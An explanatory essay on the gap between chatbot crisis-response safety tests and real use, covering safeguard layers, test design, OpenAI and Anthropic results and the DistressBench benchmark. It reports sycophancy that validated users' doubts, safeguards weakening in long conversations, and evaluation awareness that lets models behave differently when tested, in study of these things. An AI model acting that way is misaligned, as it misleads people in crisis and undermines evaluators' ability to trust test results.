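# Why chatbots that pass developers' safety tests can still fail people in real use

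## What chatbots are trained to do in a crisis and how this is tested

Some people in distress talk to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about suicide or self-harm. Developers train these chatbots to respond with a crisis referral, which is a reply that points the person to human help, such as a helpline, a clinician or someone they trust. Before releasing a new version, developers test how it handles these conversations. The chatbot almost always passes when a test message states the danger plainly. Yet in real use, the same chatbots sometimes leave out the referral, give an incomplete one, or stop giving it as the conversation goes on.

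*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that across many outside assessments, chatbots may do well on a single crisis message but struggle in the longer exchanges that resemble actual use. The protections a consumer chatbot has, and what tests of them measure, help explain how a system can pass nearly every test case and still fail some of the people who need it.

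### The layers of protection

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, distinguish between a chatbot's language model, which is a trained neural network, the product that people open on their phones, and the wider system around that product, which includes monitoring and staff. Developers put protections at all three levels.

Safety training teaches the model itself to avoid harmful answers and give protective ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the appropriate ones. Feedback from people helps define "appropriate", as does material that Anthropic generates from its own view of how Claude should behave. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm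 instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help. ChatGPT refers people in the United States to the 988 crisis line, people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, and others to an online directory of helplines. OpenAI describes this logic as built into the model's behaviour. The referral is therefore a learned tendency that may be stronger in some contexts than in others, rather than a rule that a program applies every time.

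The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's includes guidance on sensitive conversations. A developer can change a system prompt without retraining the model, so it can adjust behaviour quickly, but the change works only if the model follows the instructions.

A classifier is a separate, smaller model that scans messages. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and for people who have not logged in. Anthropic uses one to detect when a person on Claude.ai might need support, including in fictional scenarios centred on suicide. When it detects such a case, a banner appears with ways to reach a trained person by chat or phone. The banner does not depend on what Claude writes, so a person can see a helpline even if the reply leaves it out.

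OpenAI has since announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It has also added safety summaries, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which are short factual notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation into a later one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. If automated monitoring picks up a serious concern about self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert that contact, without sharing the conversation.

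Each layer is supposed to catch harms that the others miss. Wang and colleagues point out that if a model and an external classifier catch and miss the same harms, combining them may bring no benefit. Some products also lack some of the layers. Saltz and Leibowicz note that Meta offers blocking and banners for its Llama models but leaves it to outside developers to switch them on. An app built on another company's model has that model's safety training plus whatever protections the app's maker chose to add.

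### How a red-team test is built

In a red-team test, people or programs try to draw out bad behaviour before users encounter it. The term comes from security work, but in crisis testing the "attacker" is often just a written message from an imagined person in trouble. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses narrower terms: "model testing" for a predefined set of prompts, "red teaming" for human testers who try to break an application's rules, and "field testing" for people who use it as they might in ordinary life. Many crisis tests are model tests in NIST's sense. A field test with people in acute danger would be hard to justify.

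Building such a test starts with a risk category. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes AILuminate, a general safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts covering twelve hazards, one of which is suicide and self-harm. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) splits that hazard into 23 subcategories, including acute distress, suicide planning and the period after an attempt. The list of subcategories matters because any situation left off it gets no test cases.

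The next step is to write the user's messages. For DistressBench, licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote them. Their guidelines called for imperfect syntax, emotional swings and, where the distress was implicit, no clinical vocabulary. A single-turn test has one user message and one reply, while a multi-turn test has several exchanges. Both can be scripted, meaning that the user's messages stay the same whatever the chatbot replies. Of the 718 DistressBench conversations, 419 are multi-turn, and nearly all of those have exactly three user messages.

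Testers can avoid a fixed script by using a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person and answer the chatbot turn by turn. They can also take an existing conversation and have a new model continue it as if the earlier replies were its own. Anthropic does this with real conversations that users of older Claude models shared as feedback. Models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies presented as their own, so these prefilled conversations test whether a model can recover from a bad start, but not how often a conversation would start badly.

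When collecting the replies, the tester has to decide which layers to leave switched on. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without Claude's system prompt, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, likewise reports tests on the model without the product's system-level safeguards. This is a sensible way to find out whether safety training works, but the system tested is not quite the same as the product people use.

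A grader, either a person or a language model, decides whether each reply meets the test's criteria. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated grading as increasingly central to the field because it can handle many replies and treats them consistently. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a single small language model checked whether each reply contained a referral, after agreeing with the research team on all 16 items of a trial set. Rein and colleagues used a more elaborate method, giving each conversation its own list of about ten criteria on average and having three language models vote on each criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, this panel of models agreed with individual clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with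 one another.

The last step is to calculate the pass rate for publication, which is the share of test cases in which the grader judged the reply acceptable. Rein and colleagues use a variant with partial credit. Clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, and a reply's score is the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all criteria for that conversation.

### Refusing harm and giving help

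A pass can mean different things. Under AILuminate, MLCommons counts a reply in the suicide and self-harm category as a violation if it enables, encourages or endorses such acts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the measure "not_unsafe", which records whether the model avoided output that company policy disallows. Both test whether a model avoids saying things it shouldn't. Developers also check for the opposite error, refusing legitimate requests, which the GPT-6 Astra card covers separately.

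A chatbot's reply can be of little use even if it neither refuses to help nor says anything harmful. Suppose someone writes that their family would be better off without them, and the chatbot responds with kind words and some tips for sleeping better. This reply would pass a test of restraint unless the policy being tested requires a referral.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk and Refusal* that a chatbot can endanger someone who discloses suicidal thoughts by refusing to engage. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling a person to call 988 does not amount to a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and contacts that a clinician and patient draw up together. By that clinical standard, a chatbot that ends the conversation and displays a phone number may not be giving adequate support.

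Tests of whether a chatbot helps therefore specify what a good reply contains. DistressBench has criteria for recognising the crisis, calming the situation and naming suitable resources, as well as for avoiding harm, and an empty reply scores zero. Models did much better at avoiding harm than at helping, so a developer who looked only at harmlessness would think the problem was nearly solved. Across 25 models, the median share of weighted criteria met was 94.5% for harmlessness, 70.3% for resources and 46.0% for de-escalation.

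### Three sources of the gap

It is possible to state the gap between tests and use more exactly. Write R(D, S, G) for the average failure rate over a set of conversations D, when system S writes the replies and grader G decides what counts as a failure. A test estimates R(T, s, g), where T is the test's conversations, s the setup tested and g the test's grader. What users experience is R(U, p, h), where U is their own conversations, p the released product and h a judgement of whether they got the help they needed. The difference between the two rates splits into three parts:

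R(U, p, h) − R(T, s, g) =
[R(U, s, g) − R(T, s, g)] + [R(U, p, g) − R(U, s, g)] + [R(U, p, h) − R(U, p, g)]

In the first bracket only the conversations change, in the second only the system, and in the third only the standard of judgement. Any bracket can be negative, so a test can also make a chatbot look worse than it is, and errors can cancel each other out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), similarly split its forecast errors into a part due to the conversations and a part due to the technical environment, and found that the two sometimes had opposite signs.

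The conversations that real users have with a released chatbot include a different mix of cases from a test. Some tests are harder than ordinary use. OpenAI built the GPT-6 Astra tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Other tests are easier because they use messages written for the test, in which the danger is plain.

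The mix of explicit and indirect disclosures can make a model's test score much higher than its success rate in real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model responds acceptably to 99% of explicit disclosures, in which the person says outright that they are thinking of suicide, and to 70% of indirect ones. If 90% of test messages are explicit but only 20% of messages from real users in crisis are, the model will respond acceptably to about 96% of messages in the test and 76% in real use.

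| | Explicit | Indirect | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% of cases | 10% of cases | 0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 70% = 96.1% |
| Real use | 20% of cases | 80% of cases | 0.20 × 99% + 0.80 × 70% = 75.8% |

The failure rate rises about sixfold, from 3.9% to 24.2%, even though the model behaves identically in both settings and the grader makes no mistakes. Publishing a separate pass rate for each kind of disclosure would remove much of the problem, because anyone could then reweight the rates. To do so, however, they would need to know how common each kind is in real use, which is hard to find out without access to production traffic.

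The numbers are made up, but models do respond unevenly to different disclosures. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an open-source model would acknowledge the risk in 85% of first messages about past self-injury, but in only 27% of those about past suicidal thoughts. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test built on simulated conversations with adolescents, chatbots failed to respond to indirect suicide risk 52% of the time, even with a prompt written with teenagers in mind.

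A weighted average can never fall below its lowest component, so if the pass rate in real use turned out to be 60%, no mixture of these two kinds of message could explain it. Either users bring a kind of conversation that the test left out, or one of the other two brackets contributes to the low rate.

The released product may behave differently from the setup tested. The extra layers added to a model in a product should usually make it safer. In *SAFE-Teen*, the teen-aware prompt alone cut failures across all criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%, so a test without a prompt like that would overstate the failures of a product that had one. Evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to reason, that it is being tested, could instead lead tests to understate failures. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes behave differently as a result of it. A model's behaviour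 can also change gradually over the course of one conversation, which is called drift. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. If a test contained only short ones, it would miss this weakness because of the conversations it used, not because the system had changed, even though it feels that way to the user.

A grader may count something other than what the person needed. Rein and colleagues looked at conversations in which a model recognised the crisis but missed a step towards help that the clinicians had specified, which they call the recognition-action gap. In a random sample of 200 of these conversations, 94.5% offered some route to human help. A grader that checked only for any mention of a helpline or a trusted person would have passed most of them, but all of them failed the clinicians' criteria. Both counts are correct, but they measure different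 things. Repeating a measurement after release doesn't settle which one matters. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so anything those graders missed would be missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome.

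## What developers' own tests show

OpenAI admitted in an August 2025 post that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, a person who mentions suicidal intent is first given a helpline, but many messages later the chatbot might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published the post on the day that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company.

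OpenAI did not say how often this drift happened or after how many messages. But its statement is good evidence that drift occurs in real use, because the company could see production traffic and had little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content they should have, usually because they underestimated its severity. When both faults occur in one conversation, the model writes something it shouldn't and the reply still reaches the user.

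### The October 2025 figures

Two months later, OpenAI published test results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had updated GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal responses to sample messages and rated the model's replies. It had also written detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. OpenAI used an automated grader to score the model on more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. By that scoring, the updated model showed the desired behaviour 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5.

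OpenAI published three other estimates of the improvement. For one of them, reported in a technical addendum, OpenAI scored the same two versions on conversations where the user shows an intent to self-harm. The table shows all four estimates as reductions in unacceptable replies.

| Measurement | Earlier model | Fall in unacceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading, more than 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
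| Automated grading, conversations showing intent | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47% (from 12.6% to 6.7%) |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies | GPT-4o | 52% |
| Estimate from production traffic | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 65% |

All four suggest that the update removed roughly half to two-thirds of the failures counted. That is a large improvement, and it is reassuring that it appeared in clinicians' ratings as well as automated ones.

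Only the 65% figure concerns real users, and it is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the updated product still failed. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The company also introduced other safeguards while it rolled out the new model, so the model may not account for the whole reduction. And the figure covers every reply that did "not fully comply" with the guides, which could include minor lapses as well as dangerous ones.

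To estimate a failure rate in production traffic, OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations, which are rare. The company estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. As an invented example, suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000. In a million messages, it would catch 450 of the 500 that show signs of risk, but it would also flag about 1,000 ordinary ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged messages would be ordinary.

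The false alarms make the measured failure rate look lower than it is, because a chatbot rarely mishandles a harmless message. They lower the rate both before and after an update, though, so the measured percentage fall is about right as long as the detector stays the same. Missed messages distort the estimate more. If the detector mostly misses indirect disclosures, which models tend to handle worse, a 65% fall in failures among the conversations it finds is weak evidence of improvement for the people it misses.

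Small percentages of ChatGPT's users are also a lot of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. More than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share has stayed the same, at least 1.5 million people have such conversations each week, and a chatbot that failed one in a hundred of them would fail at least 15,000 people.

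### What counted as compliance

Clinicians often disagreed about which replies were acceptable. Across the three areas that OpenAI studied (self-harm, other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance on the chatbot), they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. The clinicians disagreed about more than a fifth of replies, while the automated grader failed only 9% of the updated model's replies about self-harm, so a different clinician might well have applied a different standard. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-5 is more reliable than the updated model's 91% pass rate, because the same grader judged both versions.

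The word "compliant" may also overstate what the test measured. In the October post, the score for mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 92%, and the score for emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%. The addendum has nearly identical numbers, 27.3% to 92.6% and 50.7% to 97.6%, so the two documents appear to describe the same results. In the addendum, OpenAI relied mainly on its "not_unsafe" measure. If the results are the same, a "compliant" reply was one that broke no rule, whether or not it helped the person much.

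OpenAI also tested for the problem it had admitted in August. It built a new set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, picking ones in which the model was likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. The results it charted cover conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. They address the worst part of the August example, in which the model eventually gives an answer it should have withheld. They don't show whether the model keeps offering a crisis referral late in a conversation when the user never asks for anything dangerous.

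### Why scores on hard cases are not failure rates

As with the GPT-6 Astra tests, OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, so the 91% doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed 9% of people in crisis. Developers choose hard cases because once a model passes nearly every case in a test, they can no longer use the test to find where the model needs work or to tell whether the next version is better.

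An invented example shows how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose 100,000 people have crisis conversations with a chatbot and it fails 2,000 of them, or 2%. The developer builds a test from some of those failures, trains a new model, and finds that the new model fails 30% of the test. If the same holds for all 2,000 conversations, the new model fails 600 of them. What happens in use then depends on the other 98,000, which the test left out:

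| New model's failures among the other 98,000 | Total failures | Failure rate in use | Failure rate on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (490 people) | 1,090 | 1.1% | 30% |
| 2% (1,960 people) | 2,560 | 2.6% | 30% |

In both rows, the new model does far worse on the test than in ordinary use. In the lower row, the new model also fails more people than the old one did, but the test doesn't show this. A test built from an old model's mistakes can only show whether a developer has fixed those mistakes, not whether the new model makes others.

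Such a test also favours the newer model in any comparison, because it consists of cases that an older model got wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its GPT-6 Astra card for a different test, which uses prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The company says earlier models score lower, as expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat them. The same caution applies to crisis tests that developers build from their existing models' failures. One way to avoid this bias is to replay a broad sample of real conversations through a new model before release, as OpenAI has begun to do.

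### Three tests of the same Claude models

Anthropic has published results for the same models on three kinds of test, which makes it easier to see how much the choice of test matters. In late 2025, it compared its newest models with Claude Opus 4.1, the most capable of the previous generation. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a model responded appropriately.

| Model | Single-turn, clear risk | Multi-turn | Prefilled |
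|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

All three models score within 1.5 percentage points of each other on the single-turn test. But Opus 4.1 scores 30 points lower than Opus 4.5 in multi-turn conversations and 55 points lower in prefilled ones. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in barely half of the longer scenarios, but a developer that had run only the single-turn test would have had little reason to worry about it.

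Anthropic made up the messages for the single-turn test. The scores in the table cover only messages with a clear risk, such as a person in crisis asking about methods. Anthropic also tests ambiguous messages, including fiction and indirect expressions of distress, as well as harmless ones about topics like suicide prevention research. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of the harmless requests, and Opus 4.1 refused none, so the high scores did not come from refusing every request.

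In the multi-turn test, Anthropic instead checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, and whether it avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much. A model can therefore fail by being too cautious, and the 44% of scenarios that Opus 4.1 failed are not all cases where it said something dangerous. Anthropic thinks its newer models improved partly because they are better at acknowledging a person's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them.

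The difference between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, partly because the cases and the criteria change too. A longer conversation also gives a model more chances to go wrong. If a model had a 97.2% chance of replying well to each message, however long the conversation had run, its chance of giving ten good replies in a row would be 0.972¹⁰, or about 75%. The score could therefore fall that far without any drift in the model's behavior. To detect drift, a tester would have to compare early and late replies to equally difficult messages.

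In the prefilled test, the new model takes over conversations that older Claude models sometimes handled badly. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving and calls it the harder test, yet Opus 4.5 scored higher on it than on the multi-turn test, while Sonnet 4.5 scored lower. The three tests therefore don't seem to share a single scale of difficulty, and recovering from another model's mistakes is a somewhat different skill from avoiding them.

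### Warmth and pushback

Anthropic also used prefilled conversations to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and the new models did badly. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 37%. Anthropic had filtered the self-harm conversations for bad replies but not these, so these differ from the conversations in the table in how they were selected as well as in subject.

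Anthropic attributes the pattern to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that users could find the pushback excessive. It then reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which it thinks probably explains that model's lower score. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic offers it as an interpretation of three scores, not as an experimental result. Researchers have since trained models to be warmer to test the effects.

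The trade-off does not show up in every test. In another test, a Claude model played a user across dozens of exchanges, and another model graded the conversation. All three newer models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions, where lower is better. Opus 4.5 therefore seems good at avoiding sycophancy when it has written all the earlier replies itself, but poor at reversing it when those replies are prefilled. Despite its warmth, Opus 4.5 also recovered in 91% of the prefilled conversations about self-harm. Models may change direction more easily when the danger is serious and recognisable than when the earlier replies were merely too agreeable.

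### When nobody has written the test

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It had done well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it early had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the favourable results and released the update.

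One probable cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, the trial with early users could hardly have caught the problem, because it also relied on users' opinions, and people often like agreeable answers.

The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is a less dramatic example. When OpenAI released it, the standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm, but not emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies. The company wrote tests for both that autumn, and the August model scored 50% on emotional reliance and 27% on the other emergencies. The tests used hard cases, so the scores exaggerate how badly the model did in ordinary use. Still, people had been talking to the model for weeks before OpenAI had a standard test that could reveal these weaknesses. The company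 now includes both categories in its regular testing before release.

### Newer tests and where matters stand

OpenAI's more recent tests focus on danger that becomes clear only over several messages. In May 2026, OpenAI reported on new training and on the safety summaries that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to another. Safe responses rose by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests that spanned several conversations, they rose by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

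These relative increases are given without starting points, but the starting points can't have been very high. If the share of safe responses rose by half and can't exceed 100%, it was at most 67% before the update. By the same reasoning, the share in the tests across conversations was at most 72%. The earlier system must have failed at least a third of the hard single-conversation cases, only months after OpenAI had estimated more than 95% reliability in long conversations. Both results can be right because the tests used different kinds of requests. In the October test the user asked for something plainly dangerous, whereas the May test used requests that a model might treat as ordinary if it failed to take account of what the person had said earlier.

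An inaccurate summary, however, could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as a danger to themselves when they are not. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in long conversations with simulated users designed to be realistic and difficult. The model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations involving self-harm, emotional reliance and other mental health concerns. It also improved on tests in which the user's intent becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. Earlier multi-turn tests scored only the model's last reply, while the simulations score every reply, so a lapse mid-conversation now counts against the model.

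OpenAI's published score for these simulations is the share of replies that break no policy, not the share of conversations without a violation. If 98% of replies were acceptable and failures occurred at random, only about two-thirds of 20-reply conversations would contain no violation. That share would be higher if failures clustered in a few conversations. The conversation figure matters more for someone in crisis, but publishing both would let readers distinguish a model that fails occasionally from one that fails repeatedly with a few people.

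OpenAI has also brought some of its test conditions closer to ordinary use. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, it ran the safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning settings, because that is how most people use it. The model might do better with more time to think, so tests at higher settings could overstate how safe it is for most users. The company also added tests specifically for users under 18.

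MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released that September, covers a wider range of situations, including everyday stress, difficult relationships and support for a loved one as well as emergencies. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped to build it. OpenAI argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and judged success by broad criteria fixed in advance. The benchmark is open, so other developers and outside researchers can run it. By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed both the benchmark and the simulated conversations among the tests for two more models.

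Outside evidence partly supports the developers' claim of progress. The research lab Transluce tested 77 model variants in August 2026 and found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes handle creative writing and role-play about suicide poorly.

Higher scores may also become harder to trust as models get better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) highlights a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes unchanged scores on OpenAI's alignment tests as a sign that alignment has worsened. Those tests mostly involve tasks done on a computer, and a model that recognises an artificial coding task may not recognise a simulated person in distress. But a simulated user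 who writes too neatly or opens up too readily could reveal that the conversation is a test.

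## Independent tests with scripted messages

Researchers outside the companies rarely see real users' conversations with chatbots, but they can write their own test messages, set their own standard for a good reply, and run the same scripted conversations through rival models.

Chatbots did poorly in independent tests in 2025. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of eleven studies, covers tests of 29 commercial chatbots, none of which met the criteria for an adequate response. It also found that chatbots roughly matched experts when the risk was very low or very high, but failed to distinguish the levels in between. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, October 2025) examined chatbots' content policies and their replies to simulated teenagers in a health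 crisis. Developers have since replaced many of those models. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found that newer chatbots respond much better when a simulated teenager states suicidal intent outright.

### What DistressBench measures

DistressBench, which the data company Scale AI published in October 2026, tests recent models against a more detailed standard. Rein and colleagues ran 25 models from ten companies through all 718 of its conversations, three times each, and graded the replies against 6,901 criteria. Each criterion describes one thing a reply either does or doesn't do, such as giving the number of the 988 crisis line. The criteria fall into seven dimensions, and the table shows the share of weighted criteria that the median and the best model met in each.

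| Dimension | What a good reply does | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moralization | Avoids shaming or talking down to the person | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Harmless response | Suggests nothing dangerous or illegal | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassionate engagement | Shows empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identification | Recognises the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
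| Actionable resources | Names crisis services that suit the person and place | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | Offers practical steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Disclaimers | Makes clear that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

In symbols, where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply met it and 0 if it didn't, a conversation's weighted score is:

score = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

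Suppose a conversation has four criteria: giving the 988 number (weight 18), acknowledging the person's pain (12), suggesting a calming step (10) and saying nothing harmful (10). A reply that does everything except give the number scores 32/50, or 64%. A model's overall score is its average over the three attempts and all 718 conversations.

Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, had the highest overall score at 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The clinicians also prepared a model answer for each conversation, and these answers scored 98.7%. This shows that the criteria can be met, but it isn't a fair human baseline, because the clinicians could see the criteria as they wrote and the chatbots could not. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations, and Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 40.4%.

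The very low median for disclaimers has little effect on the models' overall scores. Clinicians cut the weight of disclaimers to about 5% of the total, and leaving them out raises no model's score by more than four percentage points. Disclaimers appeared in the criteria whether or not a clinician would have thought of them, because a language model drafted each set under instructions to include one criterion per dimension.

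The low median for de-escalation is more worrying. One released model met 74.6% of these criteria, so better de-escalation is possible, but most models offered warmth with little practical help. Average scores also changed little as the danger grew. They were 70.5% when the person was thinking about harm, 70.0% when they were planning it and 71.9% when they were acting on it. However, the clinicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, so the replies could have improved as the situations demanded more, even though the scores stayed flat.

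### How far to trust the scores

The three language models on the grading panel came from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Rein and colleagues chose this panel from 455 possible ones because it agreed best with three clinicians' verdicts on the 75-conversation sample. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

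Any two clinicians gave the same verdict on about 83% of the criteria. Chance would have produced about 54% agreement, so their kappa was 0.64. The panel's kappa with the individual clinicians averaged 0.73, which suggests that using the panel instead of a clinician would probably not change the results much. The higher kappa doesn't mean that the panel judges crisis replies better than a clinician does, because a vote among three graders reduces the effect of any one grader's mistakes. A second panel, which shared no graders with the first, was stricter by 4.5 points on average but ranked the models in almost the same order.

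Meta's model was the most lenient grader on the panel, and another Meta model, Muse Spark 1.2, came first, so the grader may have biased the ranking. Rein and colleagues rescored Meta's models without the Meta grader. Muse Spark 1.2 stayed in first place, and its score fell by about as much as the scores of models from companies with no grader on the panel.

Reply length is a bigger problem. Within a given conversation, longer replies tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.43. Muse Spark 1.2 writes a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a statistical adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues think the adjustment probably goes too far, since including a helpline number or a safety plan makes a reply longer. But the benchmark doesn't penalize length, even though a person in acute distress may not read 747 words.

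The criteria reflect the clinicians' views more than the drafting model's, because the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. But they wrote for people in the United States, and all the conversations are in English, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model can direct someone in Nairobi or Lyon to a local service.

It is also unclear whether a higher score means a better reply overall. Rein and colleagues asked the clinicians whether they would send each reply. The replies they would send met only slightly more of the criteria on average (66.5%) than those they wouldn't (58.2%), and the clinicians hardly agreed about which replies to send. A DistressBench score is therefore best read as just the share of a clinician's checklist that the reply covered.

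### Recognising a crisis but missing a step

Rein and colleagues calculated the recognition-action gap using only the conversations in which a model had met every identification criterion. Across the 25 models, the final reply missed at least one criterion for resources in 12,824 of these 36,337 conversations, or 35.3%. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

A reply counts towards the gap if it leaves out any one of the steps that the clinician asked for. Nearly all of the 200 gap conversations that Rein and colleagues sampled contained some kind of referral, so the finding doesn't mean that more than a third of people in crisis got none. A reader could get that impression from TIME, which introduced its article on the research, Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026), with the statement that chatbots "frequently fail to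 refer users to resources".

| What the chatbot offered | Share of 200 gap conversations |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

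If the sample is typical, models that recognised a crisis did not direct the person to any human help about 2% of the time (5.5% of 35.3%). The usual failure was a vague or incomplete referral. A chatbot might suggest talking to a therapist when the clinician wanted it to name a crisis line or tell the person to have someone stay with them.

How much this matters depends on the danger. A suggestion to see a therapist may be enough for someone with long-standing low mood, but not for someone who may act tonight. Rein and colleagues judged that 8% of the conversations contained no response adequate to the risk. That figure may be somewhat low. A language model did most of the coding, and when one of the researchers checked 20 conversations, they disagreed with the model in six about whether the risk was imminent, each time judging the danger to be greater. No clinician has checked these judgements.

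The gap seems reliable. Rein and colleagues recalculated it from the clinicians' verdicts on the 75-conversation sample and got 38.0%, compared with 38.6% from the panel. Short replies don't explain the gap, since it was 36.5% among the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% among the longest quarter.

But the gap leaves out every conversation in which the model failed to recognise the crisis fully. Each of the 25 models made three attempts at the 713 conversations that had both kinds of criteria, giving 53,475 conversations to grade. In about a third of these, the model missed at least one identification criterion. A model that often overlooks the signs of a crisis can therefore have a small gap and still fail many people.

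### What the models preferred

A model might leave out a step because it can't recognize a good referral, or it might recognize one and still write something else. To distinguish these possibilities, Rein and colleagues took replies that had failed a criterion and paired each with a clinician's reply that met it. They asked the model that had written the failed reply which of the two was the better message to send, presenting them in random order and without identifying the model's own. Separately, they showed the model the same pair with the criterion and asked which reply met it.

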